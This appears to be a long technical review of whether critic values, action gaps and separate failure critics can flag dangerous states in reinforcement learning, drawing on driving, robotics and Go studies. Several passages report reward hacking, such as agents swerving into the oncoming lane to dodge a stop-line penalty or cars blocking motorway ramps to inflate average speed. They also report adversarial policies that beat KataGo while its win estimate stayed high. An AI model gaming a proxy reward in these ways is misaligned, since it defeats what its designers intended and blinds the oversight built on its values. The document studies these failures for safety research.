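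Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Each time the agent moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower potential. Without discounting, a full circle brings the bicycle back to the potential it started with, so the extra rewards add up to zero.

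The effect on values follows from adding up these extra rewards along any path:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. (This requires the last term to fade away, which it does if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Without discounting, the run has to end in a state with a potential of zero.) Whatever the agent does, its return from $s_0$ changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. So for any policy, good or bad,

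$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where the dash marks values under the new rewards. All the actions in a state shift by the same amount, so subtracting one from another removes the shift:

$$\max_a Q'_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q'_\pi(s,a) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The same goes for best minus average and for the variance.

If the state in which the pedestrian steps out has a potential of 200, every other state has a potential of zero, and there is no discounting, the car gains an extra 200 when it enters the state and loses 200 when it leaves. The value of continuing falls from −100 to −300 and that of braking from 8 to −192. The state's value under the best policy is then −192, well below the −95 of the unavoidable skid, but the gap between the two actions is still 108. With a potential of −200, the state's value would be 208, by far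 the highest of the four states, even though neither potential changes the road, the pedestrian or the best way to drive.

Good shaping can also erase the signal in the level of value. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equals its value under the best policy, every state's best value becomes zero, which makes learning easy. Designers therefore have a reason to aim for such potentials, and the closer they get, the less an alarm based on the level of value can distinguish risky states from safe ones. With these potentials, the pedestrian's state would have action values of −108 and 0, and the clear road 0 and −1. Both states would have a best value of 0, but the gap between actions would be 108 for the pedestrian's state and 1 for the clear road.

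The level of value is still useful when the reward function is known. Developers know what shaping they have added and can undo it by adding the potential back to the critic's output. If the reward is mostly a large penalty for collisions, a very low value still means that a collision is likely, for the reason given in the previous section. But if the reward function is unknown, a value of −60 could indicate either a probable crash or a safe state with a high potential.

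### What the gap leaves out

Shaping doesn't change the gap because the gap leaves out whatever all the actions in a state have in common, including any harm the agent can no longer avoid. The skid, with a gap of 5, is one example. The driving study by Huang and colleagues probably produced many more. Their car could steer but not brake, and all the traffic around it was slower, so it often ended up in states where it couldn't avoid a crash. If every steering angle leads to a crash, the gap is close to zero. Their method picked the 10% of states with the largest differences, so it would tend to miss these states, which a low-value alarm would flag.

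Gaps also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every gap ten times as large, so a threshold that suits one agent may be useless for another. Even with the same game and the same points, the best threshold for Torrey and Taylor's teachers in Pac-Man ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the teacher and the student. Karino and colleagues avoided the scale problem by flagging the top 10% of states, but their method flags one state in ten whether the agent is driving on an empty road or in a snowstorm. Grushin and colleagues add that earlier tests of such measures penalize false alarms but tend to ignore missed dangers.

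A large gap does not always involve danger. In Pac-Man, an important state may be one where a ghost is about to catch the player or one where the player can eat a ghost for 200 points. Another of Amir and Amir's examples is a motorway exit, which matters because missing it can cause a long delay. The gap treats a missed gain and a loss alike, so a mistake that is only inconvenient can set off the alarm, which is a new form of the problem with the traffic jam.

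Then there is the difference between the cost of an error and its likelihood, which Torrey and Taylor ran into with their students. The expected loss from the agent's own choice combines the two:

$$L(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the car fails to brake for the pedestrian one time in a thousand, its expected loss is 0.108. If it brakes needlessly on the clear road one time in five, its expected loss is 0.2. The pedestrian's state is therefore 108 times as critical as the clear road when measured by the gap, but less critical when measured by expected loss. The two measures can differ greatly. The Frogger agent had an enormous gap on the river bank because its penalty for drowning was huge, even though it never drowned.

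Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting the variance by how likely the agent is to take each action. In the pedestrian example, this gives $p(1-p)\times 108^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the car fails to brake. The result is small for a reliable driver, as it should be. But the weighting misses errors that the agent always makes. When $p$ is 1, the result is also zero, so a car that is certain to hit the pedestrian gets the same score as one that is certain to stop.

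In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a measure of this kind to language models that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, drawn from 70 questions, they repeatedly sampled the next action from the model itself and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward hardly varied at more than half of the states, but varied a lot at about 10%. This supports the idea that a few decisions determine most of the outcome, in a setting very different from Pac-Man. However, the measure would count a state as unimportant if the model always made the same mistake there.

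Sampling like this takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues used a shortcut based on entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its probability over different actions. They treated high entropy as a sign of a critical state, because the model seems to have several plausible options. Huang and colleagues had proposed the reverse, that low entropy marks a critical state. The contradiction comes from how the agents were trained. Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards random behaviour wherever it does little harm to performance, so their agents strongly favoured one action only where the choice mattered. Shen and colleagues did find higher entropy in their critical states, but their definition makes this likely, since the outcome can't vary much if the model nearly always picks the same action. An observer who knows only an agent's entropy can't tell which rule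 applies.

### How much a small error can hurt

A measure that covers every possible action includes errors no competent agent would make, but one that covers only the agent's usual actions can miss its worst faults. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure between these two, called SCRIM, which estimates how much damage a small change to a good action could do.

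They work with robots that learn by imitation. The robot trains on recorded demonstrations and tries to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. To find the states where accuracy matters most, Ciftci and colleagues freeze the robot's policy and train a second network, the adversary, to make it fail. At every step the adversary can nudge the robot's action, but only up to a fixed limit. The score of a state is

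$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j} \bar{Q}\big(s,\, \pi_E(s)+\delta\big) - \bar{Q}\big(s,\, \pi_E(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_E(s)$ is the demonstrated action, $\delta$ is the nudge and $\epsilon_j$ is the largest nudge allowed along direction $j$. The critic $\bar{Q}$ learns from a reward of −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a higher value means failure is more likely. Suppose the robot would succeed 90% of the time after the demonstrated action and 30% of the time after the worst permitted nudge. Without discounting, the two values are −0.9 and −0.3, and the score is 0.6. In practice the trained adversary supplies the nudge, because checking every possible nudge would take too long.

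SCRIM is still a difference between action values in the same state, so potential-based shaping would cancel out. The reward depends only on success or failure, so its scale is no longer arbitrary and missed bonuses can't be mistaken for danger. SCRIM still can't detect hopeless states, because a nudge can't make failure more likely when it is already certain.

In one simulated task, a robot has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The score peaks just before the grasp, as the gripper lines up over the handle. A slight misalignment at that moment can prevent a firm grip, and the hammer then falls. The two older measures, the variance of the action values and the best value minus the average, peak when the robot is in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues attribute this to the older measures' sensitivity to arbitrary actions, most of which a trained robot would never take.

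To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers trained new policies with more weight on high-scoring states, then did the same with the older measures. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 100 for each simulated task.

| States weighted by | Stacking cubes | Turning a faucet | Inserting a peg | Hammering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |
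| Variance of action values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus average | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| Nothing (all states equal) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |

SCRIM's lead is too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts. The other three averages are too close together to rank, so the older measures gave no clear benefit overall, and they made performance noticeably worse on the peg task.

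Part of SCRIM's advantage may come from its critic rather than its formula. The critics behind the two older measures were trained on runs of the unaltered policy, so they had little data on where unusual actions lead. SCRIM's critic was trained on runs in which the adversary constantly altered the actions. A fairer comparison would calculate all three measures from critics trained on the same data.

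These results measure how useful the scores are for training, not whether a high score predicts a failure. Ciftci and colleagues came closer to testing that by letting the adversary act only at high-scoring steps. In cube stacking, disturbing the top 5% of steps lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the same share of random steps. In hammering, where they disturbed 10% of steps, the drops were 20 and 1 points. So the robot is vulnerable to a deliberate attack at high-scoring steps. But random nudges of the same maximum size at those steps barely changed the success rate, so a robot whose natural errors resemble random noise might pass through most of them without failing.

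The limit on the nudge also affects which dangers are detected. Ciftci and colleagues chose it partly by trial. In cube stacking, random nudges of up to 0.005 at every step cut the robot's success rate from 72% to 24%, and nudges of up to 0.02 cut it to zero. With a limit that large, every state would look critical. A small limit suits a robot that grips slightly off-centre, but not the driving agent that ran over distracted pedestrians, because failing to brake at all is a large error. If that car had room to stop, pressing the brake slightly less would do no harm, so the state would get a low score.

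The peg task was the only one where SCRIM didn't improve training, again because of where the policy's errors were. In cube stacking, the ordinary policy copied the demonstrator least accurately in the states with high scores, so extra training there corrected serious mistakes. On the peg task, it was already fairly accurate in those states, so there was little for extra training to correct.

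## The argument that danger must be measured separately from reward

State values and action gaps both come from reward, so neither can reveal a harm that the reward leaves out or undervalues. Some researchers therefore argue that danger should be measured separately. They base this argument largely on driving, where the reward usually combines safety with speed, comfort and progress.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) divides the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and finds that most designs add them up. This is why the traffic jam in the earlier example gets a low value without being dangerous. Even the safety term may be a poor measure of harm. The simplest version deducts a fixed amount for any collision, so a bump at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a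 pedestrian at high speed. Researchers also disagree about which terms concern safety. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes penalties for speed as safety terms, whereas Abouelazm and colleagues put speed limits under traffic rules.

### How much risk driving rewards accept

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple check on whether a reward penalizes crashes enough. It compares three trips, in which a car arrives safely, stays parked, or crashes halfway. Almost anyone would prefer staying parked to crashing. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. They could estimate the returns for nine, and in seven of those the crash had a higher return than staying parked. This can happen when the progress made before the crash, or a penalty for standing still,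 outweighs the penalty for the collision. Under such a reward, a car that is certain to crash can have a higher value than one that is safely parked, so an alarm triggered by low value could flag the parked car instead of the one about to crash.

The other two rewards ranked the three trips correctly. For these, the researchers asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely and $G$ is the return of each trip, the indifference point is the $p$ at which

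$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Suppose the returns are 10 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Then $10p - 100(1-p) = 0$, so $p$ is 10/11. The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in 11. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

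The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips per crash, which is 10 here, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. If each trip is 10 km long, one collision every 105 km is acceptable under this reward. Raising that distance to a million kilometres would require a return of about −1,000,000 for a crash.

For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the United States by multiplying that age group's ordinary crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

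The comparison is rough. The human figures count collisions reported to the police, whereas a simulator may count every touch, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But these differences probably don't explain a factor of 2,000.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty small. If it is large, an agent that still drives badly may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves.

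An agent can also drive much more safely than its reward requires. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that controlled all the moving cars in a simulated scene. A car earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for each collision, and the run continued after a crash. A car that collided once and still arrived therefore got 0.25, more than it would get for staying put. Yet in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, only 0.44% of cars collided on average. Each scene lasted about nine seconds, so this is still roughly one collision per half hour of driving.

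The small penalty is a bigger problem when someone tries to infer danger from the values. A value of 0.25 could describe a car that is certain to collide once and then reach its goal, or one that never collides but reaches its goal only one time in four. This ambiguity remains even though the training produced a cautious policy.

### What newer rewards have changed

Several recent reward designs treat collisions more carefully. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) made the collision penalty grow with speed, from half strength when the car is stationary to full strength at top speed. They also added a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, which depends on distance, speed and direction of travel. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, agents trained on this reward had 21% fewer collisions on average than agents trained on the comparison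 rewards. A penalty for near misses should also make low values more useful as a warning, because they start to fall before a crash is certain.

The same design has no penalty for running out of time. With such a penalty, a car stuck behind an obstacle can lose more reward by waiting than by driving into it. If the penalty is 1 for each second of waiting and 100 for a collision, a two-minute wait is penalized more than a crash, and the car that waits has the lower value.

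*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the collision penalty depend on the force of the impact and what the car hit. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. Before training, it uses formal methods to check, among other properties, whether other rewards can make up for a loss of safety.

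Other new rewards still fail the test Knox and colleagues proposed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the language-model study *CARL*, gives a car one point for each percent of its route it completes. A collision ends the run and subtracts one point, so a crash halfway has a return of 49.

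The table shows the crash rate above which staying parked, with a return of 0, becomes the better choice for a car. It counts only the main rewards for arriving and crashing, not smaller reward terms or any separate safety constraints.

| Reward | Arriving | Crashing | Crash rate at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues, if the car doesn't arrive after a collision | 1 | −0.75 | 43 in 100 successes, so 57% of trips crash |
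| Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), at top speed | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 63% |
| Jaeger and colleagues, crash halfway | 100 | 49 | None: driving is always better |

Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty small so that an agent early in training would not be penalized for starting to drive. This worked well for training, and their agent scored 64 on a demanding driving benchmark, 42 points more than Roach, an earlier agent trained on a more complicated reward.

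A reward that works well for teaching an agent to drive can still be a poor warning of danger. With this reward, a crash lowers the car's return mostly by preventing further progress. Without discounting, a safe car has a value near 100 at the start of its route and about 1 when 1% of the route is left, while a car about to crash has a value of −1. An alarm triggered by low value would therefore go off near the end of every successful trip unless it corrected for the remaining distance.

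Some recent work still uses fixed penalties. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a return of −5 to any short stretch of driving in which the car collides with something or leaves the road by more than half a metre. Even experts still commonly design rewards by trial and error, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026). More elaborate rewards don't guarantee safer driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), agents had few collisions in traffic made up of cars like themselves but did worse in traffic that behaved differently, whether they were trained with a simple reward or a complex one.

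### How delayed, severe and rare harm disappears

Even if the reward weights every harm properly, the value can hide future harm because discounting shrinks it. *Beyond Policy Support* uses a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, which is a short horizon for a car. A penalty ten seconds away counts for a little over a third of its full size, and one thirty seconds away for about 5%. A certain crash in thirty seconds therefore lowers the value about as much as a 5% chance of crashing immediately.

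Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, analysed a simple model in which states can differ greatly in value even when their probability of catastrophe is the same. An agent moves along a number line with catastrophe at zero. In one example, it can take a safe step of +1 or a gamble that moves it forward 24 with a probability of 65% and back 30 with a probability of 35%. Its reward is the distance moved, with a discount factor of 0.95. The best policy takes the safe step in all 30 states where a lost gamble would be fatal and gambles everywhere else, so it never reaches catastrophe. Yet solving the example gives a value of roughly 30 right next to the catastrophe and about 100 far away from it, because an agent close to catastrophe must take small, safe steps before it can gamble without risking catastrophe.

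In another of Chen's examples, both actions move the agent toward catastrophe on average, and catastrophe is eventually certain from every starting state. Values still differ greatly between states, mainly because some states let the agent delay catastrophe longer. Discounting makes delay worthwhile, so the best policy gambles when catastrophe is close. It did so in all 69 declining environments that Chen tested. Value varies between states in both examples, even though the probability of catastrophe is zero everywhere in the first and one everywhere in the second. A low value does indicate that catastrophe is close in the second example, which would matter to anyone supervising an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

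Clipping, which replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit, can hide how severe a danger is. Designers usually do it to keep very large numbers from disrupting training. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), for example, clips its progress reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 before weighting it. This doesn't affect the collision penalties, but clipping those would hide differences in severity. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 1,000 for a fatal crash. A 10% chance of a scrape lowers the expected reward by 0.1, and a 1% chance of a fatal crash lowers it by 10. If the designers clip all rewards at −1, these reductions become 0.1 and 0.01, so the risk of a scrape looks ten times worse than the risk of a fatal crash. A fixed penalty for every collision has the same effect.

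Expected return can hide rare harm because it averages over all outcomes. Suppose one route always gives a return of 8.9, while another gives 10 on 99% of trips and −100 on the remaining 1%, when the car crashes. Both have an expected return of 8.9, but a measure of the worst outcomes can distinguish them. A common one is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total. For the worst 5% of trips, it is 8.9 on the first route and −12 on the second, because one in five of the second route's worst trips is a crash.

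The rarer the harm, the smaller the share of worst returns the measure should average. If the second route led to a crash on only one trip in 10,000, the average over its worst 5% would be about 9.8, higher than that of the perfectly safe route. The measure also requires a critic that learns the spread of possible returns, not just their average. And because it is still based on reward, a traffic jam with a certain return of −20 scores worse than the route where one trip in a hundred ends in a crash.

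Even with better weights, an alarm based on total reward could not distinguish a small risk of death from an annoying wait. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could express everything in money, including deaths. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would cost $11.60, the same as a delay that passengers would pay $11.60 to avoid. These weights may still be reasonable for deciding whether to make a trip.

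### High values and exploited rewards

A high value may mean that the agent is doing well, or that it has found a way to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, although Knox and colleagues object that the term implies the agent is at fault when it is correctly pursuing a flawed reward.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line on red. The line covered only the lane leading into the junction, and the agents learned a dangerous way to avoid the penalty, swinging into the oncoming lane to drive around the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a different simulator, CARLA, and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. In most of the others, the light turned red after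 the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counted as a violation but the training simulator did not.

An alarm based on high values might well miss this manoeuvre. The car avoids the penalty and saves some waiting time, so its value should be slightly higher than a stopping car's, but not extreme. The danger is hard to see in the reward because the reward contains no penalty for it.

A high return can also come from harmless but unintended behavior. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained on Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The agents received reward for standing still at a red light, so they let the short green phase pass and collected more reward at the next red. In these cases, the states with the highest expected reward were not dangerous.

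Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem more systematically. They built four environments in which the reward used for training (the proxy reward) differed from what the designers wanted (the true reward), then varied the agent's capability, for example by using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward fell sharply.

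*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes self-driving cars that earn reward for the average speed of all traffic, although the real aim is to shorten everyone's commute. The cars learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moved so freely that the average speed rose, even though the cars on the ramps stood still. A critic trained on average speed would predict a high return for the blockade.

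Researchers still test remedies in such environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes a glucose task in which an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward counts only the expected cost to the patient, while the true reward measures the risk to health, so the proxy reward can rise as the patient gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the training reward, which would reveal when the two diverge.

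*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless. But it proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges outcomes rather than actions and only approximates what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with limited capabilities can do a lot of good. More proxy reward could therefore be a good sign up to some point and a sign of danger beyond it. The proof concerns extremely capable agents and complex environments, so it provides little guidance about which moments in a car journey are dangerous.

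High value estimates are easier to interpret when the reward has a known maximum. A car trained by Jaeger and colleagues can earn at most 100 on a route, so an estimate of 150 would point to an error in the critic or a bug in the reward. This check isn't available when an agent can collect reward indefinitely.

### A critic trained only on failure

The alternative is to train a second critic that ignores speed, comfort and progress and predicts only failure. The agent can keep its ordinary reward for learning to drive. For an agent that follows policy $\pi$, the probability of a failure at some later point satisfies

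$$F_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,c(s') + (1-c(s'))\,F_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $c(s')$ is 1 if that state is a failure and 0 otherwise. Once a run has ended safely, $F_\pi$ is 0. The equation adds the probability of failing at the next step to the probability of surviving that step and failing later. If the next step has a 2% chance of failure and otherwise leads to a state with a 5% chance of later failure, the result is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. The critic can learn this probability in the same way that an ordinary critic learns expected reward.

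The table applies it to the four invented driving situations from the first section. The car fails to brake for the pedestrian one time in ten and otherwise drives perfectly.

| State | Value under the car's own policy | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable skid | −95 | 100% |
| Traffic jam | −20 | 0% |
| Pedestrian stepping out | −2.8 | 10% |
| Clear road | 10 | 0% |

Unlike the value, the failure critic ranks the pedestrian as more dangerous than the traffic jam, and it gives the jam the same score as the clear road.

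A failure critic can also compare actions. When the pedestrian steps out, the probability of failure is 100% if the car continues and 0% if it brakes, a gap of 100 percentage points. In the skid, the probability is 100% either way, so the gap is zero. Whether to measure reward or failure is therefore a separate choice from whether to use a level or a gap. SCRIM, Ciftci and colleagues' measure for robots, already combines a gap with a critic that learns only from success and failure.

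The equation has no discount factor, so a failure thirty seconds away counts as much as an immediate one. But in a game that always ends with the player's death, $F_\pi$ is 1 in every state. The critic therefore needs either a time limit, as precision did, or a discount factor, which brings back some of the problems with delayed harm.

A probability of failure also omits severity. A scrape and a fatal crash both count as 1, just as they count equally under a fixed penalty. Designers can train a separate critic for each kind of failure, or replace the 1 with a severity score. With a severity score, the output reflects both how likely harm is and how bad it would be, but people have to agree on how much worse one harm is than another.

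### Learning about rare failures from weaker agents

A critic needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used failures from partly trained versions of the agent. These versions fail much more often than the final one, and the researchers expected them to fail in similar situations.

The researchers tested the idea in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid standing from a random starting posture, and a fall counted as a failure. During training, the researchers recorded each starting condition, whether the agent failed, and how far its training had progressed. Where training added random variation to the agent's actions, they also recorded the amount of variation. They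 then trained a network to predict failure from these records.

The predictor can work even if it gets the overall failure rate wrong. Suppose an early version of an agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one from every start. Its failures still show which starts are the hardest, and they provide 1,000 times as many examples to learn from. The approach doesn't work if the final agent fails in ways that the early versions never did.

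To find failures, the researchers drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the median, across five agents, of the expected number of runs before the first failure.

| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen by the predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
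| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more runs than that for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, so someone running an ordinary evaluation could easily have concluded that the agent never fell. Replaying starts that had led to failures in training was also slower than using the predictor, taking a median of about 10,000 runs for the humanoid. In one case, replaying them revealed no failures because the final agent had learned to handle all of those starts.

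In the driving task, using the predictor cut the search for a failure from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes. With the five minutes needed to train the predictor included, the overall speed-up was 27 times. For the humanoid, the overall speed-up was 61 times.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails, a question that developers of self-driving cars also face, with far rarer failures. Testing only the hardest starts would make the agent look much worse than it is, so they tested hard starts more often but gave failures from them less weight. If a start came up ten times as often as it would in normal use, a failure from it counted as a tenth of a failure. The resulting estimate is correct on average, even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start where the agent can fail has some chance of being selected.

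This method needed 750 runs in the driving task to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The researchers then tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing left 36 of them tied with no failures, but with the predictor they chose an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

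These are strong results for choosing what to test, but they don't show how well a failure critic would work as an alarm on a moving car. The critic rated only the conditions at the start of a run, and Uesato and colleagues did not report how many dangerous moments it would have flagged or missed later in the run.

The study also did not compare the predictor with low values from the agent's own critic, which is the comparison that matters most here. Its baselines were random testing and replayed failures. The driving agent earned reward for moving forward without crashing, and the humanoid for standing without falling. Both rewards depended closely on avoiding failure, so low critic values might have worked nearly as well as the predictor. A separate measure of danger should have a larger advantage when the reward also depends on many other things.

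### If the reward is defined as harm

Defenders of extreme values can reasonably reply that a failure critic's output is itself an expected return. Uesato and colleagues define theirs as the value function of an adversary that receives a reward of 1 for each failure, without discounting. With a reward of −1 instead, a value of −0.3 means a 30% chance of failure, and the lowest values mark the states where failure is most likely. On this view, extreme values do indicate danger when the reward measures only failure, and the mistake was to use a reward that measured other things as well.

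The reply is correct, but it requires more than the original proposal, which needed only the value estimate that the agent already produces. A driving agent can't usually learn its task from a reward that contains only harm. *DriveMind* (2025) notes that with a penalty for collisions and no reward for progress, the best strategy is often to stay still, and an agent trained this way ended up driving at close to zero speed. The harm-only value therefore has to come from an additional critic.

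Measuring danger separately also requires someone to define harm, because a failure critic predicts only the kinds of failure that people chose to record. The driving predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* learned to predict collisions with walls, so it would not have helped detect other dangers. Rupprecht and colleagues, by contrast, hoped that a search for extreme values could find hazards that nobody had listed.

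Even after people define harm and train a critic on it, the critic's estimates may be inaccurate. The pedestrians in Rupprecht and colleagues' simulator were careful, so a failure critic trained there would have had almost no collisions with people to learn from and might have rated a person in the road as perfectly safe.

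## Whether the agent's estimates are right where danger lies

Low values, action gaps and failure probabilities all come from a trained network. The network is usually most accurate in the states the agent visits most, which are seldom dangerous.

### Why a critic can miss danger

Training reduces a critic's average error, which can be low even if the critic is badly wrong in a rare, dangerous state. Suppose the true value is 10 in almost every state, but −100 in one state out of 10,000, where the agent is about to crash. A critic that outputs 10 everywhere has a mean squared error of 110²/10,000, or 1.21. A critic that is off by 1.1 in every state has the same mean squared error, but it would work well as an alarm because it rates the crash state close to −100.

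More examples of failure would help, such as those that SCRIM's adversary and Uesato and colleagues' weaker agents provided.

Q-learning adds a bias of its own, because it values a state by its best-looking action. If the estimates $\hat{Q}$ contain random errors, the maximum tends to pick out the errors that are too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big]$$

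Suppose a car is in a hopeless state where all ten available actions have a true value of −100, and the network has a 10% chance of wrongly rating any given action at 10. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it does, the state's value appears to be 10, so a low-value alarm would not go off. The action gap appears to be 110, so an alarm based on the gap would go off, but it would wrongly indicate that the right action could still save the car.

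During training, the agent tends to try the overrated action and learn from the bad result, but this corrects its estimates only for the states it visits. A common remedy, double Q-learning, picks the action with one set of estimates and takes that action's value from another. If the two sets made independent errors, the chance of overrating the hopeless state would fall from 65% to 10%. But two networks that learn from the same experience will probably share some errors, especially about states missing from that experience.

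Unfamiliar inputs can mislead any critic, as the distracted pedestrians may have done in Rupprecht and colleagues' simulator. A critic can also learn to value the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, being near the end had predicted the reward as well as being near the coin, so a critic could learn to value the end of the level without making any errors. Once the coin has moved, such a critic predicts a high return at the end of the level, where there is no longer any reward.

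Rare patterns can lead an agent to wrong estimates even when the rules and the goal stay the same. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a puzzle in the board game Go in which Black has to save a group of stones. The solution involves an unusual manoeuvre in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. In one position, a network gave White a value of 0.99, where 1 is a certain win, and in the next it gave Black −0.61. Both estimates favoured the wrong player, possibly because the manoeuvre is rare in the training data.

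### KataGo's win estimate before a loss

Go is a good test of a critic's accuracy because the reward depends only on winning, which is what the players care about. The value of a position is therefore the probability of winning from it.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. One part of its network proposes moves and another estimates its chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. Their best opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games, although a search that long takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

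The opponent was weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring.

In these games, KataGo's win estimate typically stayed above 99% most of the way through and then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling at a predicted loss. A supervisor watching for a low estimate would have seen nothing unusual while there was still time to save the stones.

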